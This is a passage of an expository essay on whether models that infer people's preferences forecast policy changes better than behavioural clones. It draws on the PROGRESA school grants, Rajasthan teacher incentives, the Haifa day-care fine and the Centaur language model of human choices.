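BART is also weak evidence for inferred rewards over clones, because Train's model of the trip to work is both an estimate of a reward and a clone that takes the features of each option as inputs. Its partial success shows the value of describing options by their features. A trip to work is a single decision, so the forecast did not require re-solving a problem in which today's choice affects tomorrow's.

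### School grants in Mexican villages

PROGRESA, a Mexican anti-poverty programme, provided a much cleaner test. From 1998 it gave poor rural families cash if their children attended at least 85 per cent of school days. Payments averaged 55 dollars a month, about a quarter of family income. To measure the effects, officials randomly chose 320 of 506 villages to receive the grants first. In *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model of Child Schooling and Fertility* (2003), Todd and Wolpin fitted a model without data on families who were receiving grants, then predicted what those families would do. They later published the study as *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (2006), but the figures here come from the 2003 version.

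In the model, parents decide each year whether to have another child and whether each older child goes to school, works for pay or stays at home. They look ahead until the mother is 59. The state includes the ages and schooling of all the children, which makes an exact solution impossible, so the researchers calculated long-run values at 2,500 states and used a fitted formula for the rest. The model also allows for three types of family, which differ in tastes and earning power.

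The old records had no variation in the price of schooling, so the researchers used variation in the wage a child could earn, which is part of the cost of going to school. Wages depended on the distance to the nearest city, and the researchers assumed in their model that this distance did not affect how much families valued schooling. They inferred how families traded money against school from how families responded to wages. They then added the grant to the budget of every family whose child attended, and solved the model again.

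For girls aged 12 to 15 in the villages with grants, the predicted attendance rate was 74.9 per cent and the observed rate was 74.4 per cent. For boys, the rates were 77.1 and 76.3 per cent. Both predictions were within one percentage point of the observed rate, although the data contained no precedent for the programme.

Predicting the change in attendance is a harder test than predicting its level. For girls, the model predicted that the grant would raise attendance by 10.1 percentage points in one comparison, and the experimental estimates ranged from 7.9 to 10.3 points, depending on the method. The model predicted a similar effect for boys, but the experimental estimates were smaller and usually indistinguishable from zero. A clone would have predicted no change, which was clearly wrong for girls but hard to rule out for boys. The boys' result may be partly due to chance, since the experiment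 showed similar effects for both sexes when Todd and Wolpin included landowning families, whom their model left out.

The way these effects are calculated also makes the model look slightly more accurate than it was. Each effect is the predicted attendance rate with the grant minus the actual rate without it. The model's own predictions without the grant were up to 5 points too low for this age group, so subtracting those instead would often have given larger effects.

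The model's worst errors were for children who had finished primary school but were behind for their age. It overpredicted attendance by 7.2 points for girls and 8.4 for boys. These groups were small, so the experiment does not measure the effect on them precisely.

Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago (2010), in *Education Choices in Mexico*, used the same experiment to check one of the assumptions behind the forecast. A model fitted without grant data has to assume that a peso of grant has the same effect as a one-peso cut in child wages. They included the villages with grants in their estimation, which let the two effects differ, and found that the grant's effect on the value of schooling was about four times as large. A statistical test firmly rejected equal effects. In their model, cutting child wages by 44 per cent, roughly the size of the average grant, raises attendance by only 2.1 per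 cent.

The forecast did surprisingly well if the assumption was that wrong, possibly because other errors offset it. When Attanasio and colleagues fitted a version of their own model to boys in the control villages alone, the coefficient on the wage was 0.36 instead of 0.10, not far from the 0.43 they found for the grant with the full data. The two versions use different discount factors, so the coefficients are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that a model can forecast one policy well while misdescribing the preferences behind it. It might then fail on a different policy, such as a ban on child labour.

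Attanasio and colleagues also found that the programme raised child wages, because fewer children were available for work. Higher wages draw some children back out of school. Todd and Wolpin held wages fixed and acknowledged this as a limitation. A subsidy that covers a whole village therefore changes child wages as well as the payment the analyst adds to the reward.

### Teachers paid by the day

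Esther Duflo, Rema Hanna and Stephen Ryan tested a model in the opposite direction, fitting it to people who faced an incentive and using it to predict the behaviour of people who did not. In *Incentives Work* (2012), they studied one-teacher village schools run by the charity Seva Mandir in Rajasthan, India. In half the schools, chosen at random, the teacher had a pupil take a time-stamped photograph at the start and end of each day. The charity used the photographs to set the teacher's pay, which was 500 rupees a month plus 50 rupees for every day worked beyond the tenth. Teachers in the other schools received a flat 1,000 rupees a month. Teachers were absent 42 per cent of the time in those schools and 21 per cent of the time in the schools with cameras.

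Under the pay rule, working one day can change what a teacher earns for later days in the month. With four working days left, a teacher who has worked 15 days earns another 50 rupees for each day she comes in, but one who has worked five cannot pass ten days and earns nothing extra. On the first day of the next month, the count restarts and both face the same incentive. Duflo and colleagues could compare attendance across such days to estimate how much teachers valued money relative to a day off.

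The main difficulty is that a teacher who has missed most of the month may be ill. If she also misses the last four days, a simple model would attribute this to the weak incentive and overestimate her response to pay. The preferred versions of the model therefore allow for differences between teachers and for reasons for absence that persist from day to day.

Duflo and colleagues fitted the model to the teachers with cameras, then used it to predict attendance in the schools with flat pay and attendance after Seva Mandir later changed the pay schedule. The preferred model did reasonably well on both tests. The first test is flawed because the schools with flat pay also had no cameras. If monitoring itself made teachers come to work more often, the model's estimate of the effect of money could include some of the effect of monitoring, or the reverse.

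This test was easier in one respect than the Mexican one, because the analyst had already seen teachers respond to payments for attendance and only had to predict their behaviour under different amounts. Todd and Wolpin had to infer the value of a grant from the response to something else.

### Forecasts that nobody has checked

Most studies that use inferred preferences do not test their forecasts against behaviour after a change. Gillingham and colleagues' forecast for Danish car taxes has not been tested against a real tax cut. In 2026 Lee and colleagues used inferred preferences to study the pricing of serialised fiction, but they also did not compare their forecast with behaviour at the new prices. Testing the first forecast would require Denmark to change a national tax, whereas a publisher could test the second within weeks by charging randomly chosen readers different prices.

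Rawat and Rust compare such calculations to "crash testing" a policy on a computer before anyone implements it. These tests are informative only if researchers have checked the model against how people responded to real policy changes, just as engineers must check a crash simulator against real collisions.

Researchers also use models that have passed a test to make forecasts that nobody checks. Todd and Wolpin used their model to compare PROGRESA with alternatives, and calculated that paying only for the sixth grade and above, with larger grants that kept the total cost the same, would increase the gain in schooling by about 25 per cent. In the same model, an unconditional payment of 5,000 pesos a year would achieve about a fifth of the original gain at roughly ten times the cost. Results from Attanasio and colleagues' model also support moving money from primary to secondary school. The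 agreement is some evidence for this change because the two models have different assumptions, but both rely on data from the same villages.

### Past policies as inputs

A clone can learn the effect of a policy from past variation in it, as in the example of depots with different subsidies. Todd and Wolpin accept that the variation need not be in the policy itself. If tuition fees have varied, a clone that takes the fee as an input can predict what would happen if the government paid students to attend, because the payment acts like a negative fee.

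Some algebra shows how far this idea can go. Suppose a Mexican family has an income of $y$, its child can earn $w$, and the government offers a grant of $b$ for attending school. The family can spend

$$y+b \quad\text{if the child studies},\qquad y+w\quad\text{if the child works}.$$

A family with an income of $y$, a child wage of $w$ and a grant of $b$ for sending the child to school has the same two spending options as a family with no grant, an income of $y+b$ and a child wage of $w-b$. For example, a family with an income of 1,000 pesos, a child wage of 600 and a grant of 200 can spend 1,200 pesos if the child attends school or 1,600 if the child works, and so can a family with no grant, an income of 1,200 and a child wage of 400. A clone trained on families without grants could therefore predict the effect of a grant without learning a reward, once the analyst changes its income input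 to $y+b$ and its wage input to $w-b$.

The method works only if the two families also have the same tastes and view the money the same way. Richer parents may value school more, and PROGRESA paid the grants to mothers, who may spend them differently from a child's wages. The algebra also leaves out the future, even though a family expecting several years of grants may keep a child in school now to qualify for larger payments later. A structural model can account for such planning, but without data on grants it still depends on the assumptions about tastes and money.

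Past variation in a policy also misleads a clone if the policy was set in response to the behaviour being predicted. If a government gives larger grants to villages where attendance is low, a clone may predict that grants reduce attendance. Assigning grants at random prevents this error. Both kinds of model must extrapolate when a new policy goes beyond anything in the records. Suppose attendance is 60 per cent without a grant and 70 per cent with a grant of 200 pesos. For a grant of 1,000 pesos, a straight line predicts attendance of 110 per cent and a softmax curve predicts 93 per cent. The second figure is possible, but the data on small grants do not show that it is right.

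Todd and Wolpin summarise two older studies that compared the approaches directly. Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise (1992) studied a firm whose pension rules encouraged people to stay until 55 and leave before 65. In 1982 the firm offered workers over 55 a bonus to retire. A dynamic model fitted to earlier data predicted the departures better than a probit model, which relates choices to current circumstances without inferring preferences. This is close to the comparison needed to test cloning, but it covers only one firm and one bonus.

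Keane and Wolpin (1997) fitted a model of career choice to data on young American men and forecast their later occupations. For white-collar jobs, its forecasts were more accurate than those of a model without inferred preferences, but for blue-collar jobs they were less accurate. A version in which people ignored the future gave implausible forecasts. No policy changed in this study, so it mainly tests how well each model extrapolates to older ages.

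### The argument over credibility

The strongest objection to structural forecasts is that readers cannot tell which of the many assumptions behind them produce the answer. Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke made this objection in *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics* (2010). They argued that empirical economics had become more believable because researchers increasingly looked for experiments, or for policies that happened to resemble them, and explained clearly where the variation came from. Checking whether a lottery was fair is much easier than checking a claim about the distribution of unobserved shocks to a family's taste for schooling.

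Todd and Wolpin (2023), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, trace part of this movement to a 1986 study by Robert LaLonde. LaLonde tried to reproduce the result of a randomised trial of a job-training programme with the statistical methods that economists used when they had no trial. The methods disagreed with one another and often missed the experimental answer by a wide margin. The result weakened confidence in all conclusions that depended on modelling instead of research design, including structural forecasts, which LaLonde had not tested.

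Angrist and Pischke could also point to structural forecasts that had failed. In a 2006 paper, Craig Peters compared simulated and actual fares after five US airline mergers of the 1980s and found the standard simulations inaccurate. Much of the error came from the airlines' costs and conduct rather than travellers' demand, so a correct model of consumers would not have been enough to predict the fares.

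Michael Keane replied in *A Structural Perspective on the Experimentalist School* (2010) that experiments also rest on assumptions. An experiment gives the effect of one treatment on one group at one time, and anyone who applies the result to a different treatment needs a theory of why the original treatment worked. In his view, structural researchers differ in that they write their assumptions down. Rust argues, in his survey with Rawat, that experience and experiments are too slow or too expensive for many decisions.

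For the effect of PROGRESA as the government ran it, the experiment is more credible than any model. But it cannot give the effect of doubling the grant, because no village received double, so estimating that requires a model. Todd and Wolpin add in their 2023 survey that experiments make structural models easier to check. Random assignment gives the two groups the same mix of unobserved tastes, so if a model fitted to one group mispredicts the other by more than chance would explain, the model is at fault.

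Researchers can use an experiment to test a model or to estimate it. Todd and Wolpin left the families with grants out of the estimation, so they could test their forecast on families the model had not been fitted to. Attanasio and colleagues used those families to estimate the model, which let them drop an assumption that turned out to be false but left no separate group for a test. A researcher can test a model first and then re-estimate it with all the families, but the final model, which policymakers would use, is then untested.

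### When a payment changes what people want

All these forecasts add a payment to a reward that otherwise stays the same. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini gave the best-known reason to doubt that the rest of the reward stays the same in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). They observed ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels for parents who were more than ten minutes late to collect their children. Lateness rose, eventually settled at about twice its earlier level, and stayed at that level after the centres abolished the fine.

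Suppose parents are late 10 per cent of the time and the fine is worth 0.5 in units of reward. A model that subtracts 0.5 from the old reward predicts that lateness will fall to 6.3 per cent. A clone still predicts 10 per cent. If lateness rises to 20 per cent, the clone's prediction is closer.

One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and stopped feeling guilty once they were paying for it. In that case the fine changed the reward. Gneezy and Rustichini also considered an explanation in which parents' beliefs change but their tastes do not. Before the fine, parents did not know how a centre would react if they were often late, and they inferred from the small fine that nothing worse would happen. A model that represented those beliefs might have predicted this change. The records from before the fine would not show which explanation applies, and neither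 kind of model could have learned the size of the effect from them.

It is unclear how common such reversals are. More money produced more attendance in both Mexico and Rajasthan. The day-care fine was small and replaced an unspoken obligation, and that combination may make a reversal more likely. A clone trained on centres with and without fines would have learned the effect, whatever caused it, so varied records of behaviour are more useful here than a better model of preferences.

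### Clones trained on many environments

If a clone can learn from past policies, one trained on enough different situations might learn how people respond to change in general. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, by Isaiah Andrews, Drew Fudenberg and colleagues, tests a simple version of this idea. The task is to predict the sure amount of money that a person would value as much as a given lottery. Andrews and colleagues collected data from many earlier experiments, which used different people and lotteries, and treated each experiment as a separate domain. They compared two economic models of risk, expected utility and prospect theory, with flexible machine-learning methods that had no theory of preferences.

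The flexible methods predicted better when the training and test data came from the same domain, and the economic models predicted better when the test data came from a new one. Defenders of inferred preferences would expect this. A model with a few parameters, such as how strongly someone dislikes risk, cannot fit the peculiarities of one experiment, so those peculiarities distort its predictions for the next one less. The task involves single decisions, though, so the result supports a restrictive theory of choice more than it supports re-solving a dynamic problem. The guarantees that Andrews and colleagues derive for predictions in new domains also assume that the new domain comes from the same population as the old ones, whereas a government that tries something unprecedented is not drawing at random from past policies.

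In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues took the idea much further with Centaur, described in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They took Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and trained it on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments containing more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. They trained it to predict each recorded choice from the instructions and everything that came before, which is behavioural cloning with a description of the environment as an input.

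In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data better than specialised cognitive models did. It also did well when Binz and colleagues changed the story around a task, added a third option to a two-option task, or gave it a kind of problem it had not been trained on. An ordinary clone with a fixed list of actions could not have predicted choices of the added option.

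Critics doubt that Centaur responds to a task's rules as this suggests. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions in some tasks with an order to always press the same key. A person would obey, but Centaur often still predicted the choices people had made under the original instructions. A forecast would describe the new policy in the instructions, so a clone that does not respond to them would predict the old behaviour with high confidence.

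Centaur predicts each choice after seeing the person's real earlier choices, which contain many clues about the next one. When Sabrina Namazova and colleagues had it generate whole sequences of behaviour by itself, the results differed systematically from those of people. The driving clones that relied on the car's past movements had the same weakness. A forecast for a new policy has to generate the whole sequence, because no real choices under the policy exist yet.

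The number of environments may limit such a clone more than the number of choices does. Ten million choices from 160 experiments provide a lot of evidence about behaviour in each experiment, but only 160 examples of how behaviour depends on the design, apart from variation within experiments. By 2003, Todd and Wolpin could list school-grant programmes like PROGRESA in seven other countries. A clone trained on the families in all eight would have had millions of decisions but only eight sets of rules. It could have learned more from differences within each programme, such as PROGRESA's larger grants for older children and for girls in secondary school, but it could not have learned what happens when a government tries a rule that none of the eight had used.
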